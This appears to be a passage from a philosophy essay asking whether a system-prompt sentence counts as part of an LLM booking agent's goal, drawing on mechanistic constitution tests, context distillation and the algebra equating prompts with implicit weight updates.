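The test gives the same results for the sentence and the weights throughout. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the test by treating it as a check for continuous influence in both directions. On that reading, only the plan file clearly passes, so the test excludes the weights as well as the sentence.

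Craver and colleagues' bicycle example explains why the test misses the weights. The bottom bracket is the part of the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedaling gets you nowhere, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by adjusting the bracket, and pedaling doesn't change it. They think every mechanism depends on stable structures like this one, which are parts of it even though they don't show up in top-down experiments. The bracket lies between the pedaling and the motion because it is involved in the turning of the spindle, an event that lies between them.

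The weights fit this description well, since they are involved in every step between the customer's request and the booking, but the sentence about cheap fares fits it too. The sentence was in the context window when the request arrived, it doesn't change, and the model uses it at each step. If being a stable structure that makes the process possible is enough for the weights, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for the sentence.

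Three changes to the test would admit the weights and exclude the sentence, but each has a cost.

The internalist's simplest option is to insist on Craver's original first condition and say that the weights are part of the model while the prompt isn't. But this assumes what the internalist wants to show, and Baumgartner and Wilutzky think that anyone who applies the test to extended minds has to set the condition aside for that reason. Krickel's weaker version doesn't beg the question, but it doesn't exclude the prompt either, because the prompt's tokens sit in the same machine's memory as the weights while the agent works.

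Krickel's condition about different versions of a task gives another way to test for constitution. The model runs on the same weights whether it is booking flights or helping a student with an essay, while the sentence about cheap fares appears only in the travel company's conversations. If we ask which parts occur in all the model's work, then of the two, only the weights qualify. But that question is about the model's general ability to pursue goals, not the goal of finding cheap fares. If we ask only about the booking agent, the sentence is there every time, whatever the date, the city or the customer.

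The last way is to change where the process begins. If it begins when the sentence arrives and ends when the agent has the goal, then the sentence is the input, like the touch on the worm's head, and lies outside the process, while the weights lie within it. This seems the right way to describe how the agent gets its goal, but not how it pursues the goal an hour later, when the sentence is already in place and a customer's message is the input.

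### Turning a prompt into weights

The weights and the sentence would be even harder to separate if one could replace the other, and engineers have known for some years how to train weights to replace a prompt. In context distillation, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021, engineers give a model a prompt and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token in many texts. They then train a copy of the model, without the prompt, to match those probabilities as closely as possible. The copy behaves more or less as if it had the prompt.

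If the travel company did this with its sentence about cheap fares, it could delete the system prompt and the agent would still book the €95 flight. The sentence would then be a cause of the goal but not part of it. Rewriting every remaining copy of the sentence would not affect any booking, while changing the weights would still change what the agent pursues. Training is a past event that produced the weights, so someone who says that weights are parts of a model's goals doesn't have to say that the training is.

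For the prompted agent, by contrast, editing the sentence in its prompt today changes what it books tomorrow, because the provider will process the new text. So the sentence is more like the weights than like the texts the model was trained on. The closest thing the prompted agent has to training is the model's first pass over the system prompt, which happens once and produces stored keys and values.

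More recent work claims something stronger than distillation, which is that a prompt already acts as a change of weights without any training. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Dai and colleagues in 2023 and Dherin and colleagues in 2025. Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, work with a single block of a model, which consists of a self-attention layer followed by a small network. Suppose that the agent is processing a word in the customer's message. Let *z* be the list of numbers that the attention layer would pass on for that word if the system prompt weren't there, and *z*′ the list it passes on with the prompt in place. The small network begins by multiplying this list by a table of weights, *W*. In the simplest case, the prompt has exactly the same effect on the block's output as adding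 the following table to *W*:

Δ*W* = *W*(*z*′ − *z*)*z*ᵀ / (*z*ᵀ*z*)

Here *z*ᵀ is *z* written as a row instead of a column, so *z*ᵀ*z* is a single number, the sum of the squares of the entries of *z*. The formula works because, when the new weights are multiplied by the old list *z*, the factor *z*ᵀ*z* cancels and leaves *Wz* + *W*(*z*′ − *z*), which equals *Wz*′. The original weights produce the same result when the prompt is there, so everything later in the block is the same too.

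For a small example, let *z* be (1, 1), let *z*′ be (3, 1), and let *W* multiply the first number by 1 and the second by 2. With the prompt, the result is (3, 2). The difference between the two lists is (2, 0), which *W* leaves as (2, 0), and *z*ᵀ*z* is 2. The table to add is therefore:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 1 |
| Second row | 0 | 0 |

With this added, the weights turn the old list (1, 1) into (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 2 × 1) = (3, 2) without the prompt, the same result as with it.

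The added table has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row, so it is a very simple change to the weights. Many other tables would have the same effect on this word, but Dherin and colleagues show that theirs is the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.

The formula assumes that the block has no skip connections, which are paths that carry a copy of a token's numbers around a layer. Real models have them, so the change has two parts, one to the table of weights and one to a list of numbers that the network adds to its output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any block, with a more realistic arrangement of skip connections. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* extends it to blocks like those of Google's Gemma models, which also require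 changes to the layers that rescale the numbers.

The equality follows from algebra, so the measurements matter less here than they would for an empirical claim. *A Simple Generalisation* includes a five-layer model that had learned to do linear regression, finding the straight-line rule behind the examples in its context. We can learn little from such a small model about how a booking agent behaves, but the algebra doesn't depend on the model's size.

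### Same output, different parts

The sentence is equivalent to a change in the weights only in output. Dherin and colleagues say explicitly that the version with changed weights is a different computation, which the hardware never performs, and they call the weight changes implicit for that reason. This weakens any argument from the equivalence that the sentence, like the weights, is part of the model and perhaps part of its goal.

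Two systems can produce the same output without having the same parts. If a cook leaves a 100-gram weight on her kitchen scale, every reading goes up by 100 grams, just as it would if she had moved the zero. The readings wouldn't show whether she had changed the scale or added something that isn't part of it. Likewise, if adding a sentence to the prompt has the same effect on output as changing the model's weights, that doesn't show that the sentence is part of the model. It also doesn't show that the sentence is only a cause, even though changing the weights would have made it unnecessary.

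The sentence is also not equivalent to any single change of weights, because the change depends on *z*, which differs from word to word. Suppose the next word has the list (1, 2), and the prompt again adds 2 to the first number, giving (3, 2). The original weights turn this into (3, 4). The weights changed to suit the previous word would instead turn (1, 2) into (4, 4). The prompt therefore corresponds to a different weight change for each token in each block. Context distillation produces one set of weights for all tokens, but it matches the prompted model only approximately.

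So the equivalence helps a defender of the prompt less than it seemed to. She could use Clark and Chalmers's parity principle to argue that, since we would count a lasting weight change as part of the agent's goal, we should also count a sentence that does the same job. But the weight changes that exactly match the sentence's effect are temporary, and the only lasting change is an inexact match. The sentence itself and the numbers stored for it do last through the whole conversation. That supports the argument from poise, but the algebra adds nothing to it.

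The equivalence does weaken one argument against the prompt. An internalist might say that weights determine how a model thinks while prompts only give it something to think about, and that a goal belongs with the weights. Within a block, though, either can produce the same change in output, so we can't distinguish them by their effect on the output. The internalist would have to appeal to how the model stores and uses them, where there are real differences. The model uses the same weights in every conversation but the prompt's sentence only in this one, and the sentence acts through attention, which can give it more or less influence.

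### Do we need the distinction?

All of these tests presuppose a distinction between causes and parts, which Ross and Ladyman claim mature sciences manage without. Kersten (2016), in a commentary on *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, reports that they regard the question of whether cognition extends as largely verbal. This fits their wider view that relations are more basic than the things they relate. If all there is to know about a hydrogen atom is the mathematical structure of its interactions, it may be pointless to ask which interactions are inside it.

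Ross and Ladyman criticize Adams and Aizawa partly for relying on everyday objects. In a blog post of August 2010, Aizawa quotes one of his and Adams's statements of the thermostat example, calls it "pretty tame", and is surprised that Ross and Ladyman find the basis of such discussions naive. He is right about the thermostat, but its metal strip has visible edges, unlike a goal, so we can't learn from the example whether there is a fact about where a goal ends.

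In another post from that month, *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"*, Aizawa notes that the word has at least two meanings. In one sense, a thing constitutes a process if it is one of the parts that give rise to the process. The experiments on monkeys and worms depend on this meaning, which is narrower than the picture Ross and Ladyman attack, in which the world is a set of containers.

The best answer to Ross and Ladyman comes from those experiments. Physics and economics may have no use for the distinction, but neuroscientists use it routinely. When neurons become more active, blood flow near them increases, and brain scanners detect the change. Researchers don't conclude that the increase is part of the computation. Kaplan explains that it comes slightly later than the firing, so an experimenter who could suppress only the increase would expect the task to go on as before. Similarly, neuroscientists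 count the channels that let charged particles into a neuron as part of its electrical signal, and usually treat the pumps that restore the balance as a background condition. These judgments guide what they study next, so the distinction is not merely verbal.

Ross and Ladyman could reply that each of these judgments is about what would happen if an experimenter changed something, so they are causal judgments and there is no separate relation of constitution for them to be about. Craver and colleagues have revised their own test and now explain parthood as a position in a chain of causes, which gives this reply some force. They also agree with Ladyman and Ross that the parts of mechanisms are only one kind of composition, so they don't claim to have one distinction that works in every science.

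Even with that concession, some questions about the booking agent are not merely verbal, because once we choose a process, the causal facts determine what lies within it. If we want to know how the agent came to prefer cheap fares, the sentence is an input, and if we start with the manager's email, even the menu setting is within the process. If we want to know why the agent passed over the €60 flight when the customer wrote to it this morning, the process begins with her message. By then the sentence is already in the context window, and the menu setting no longer makes any difference.
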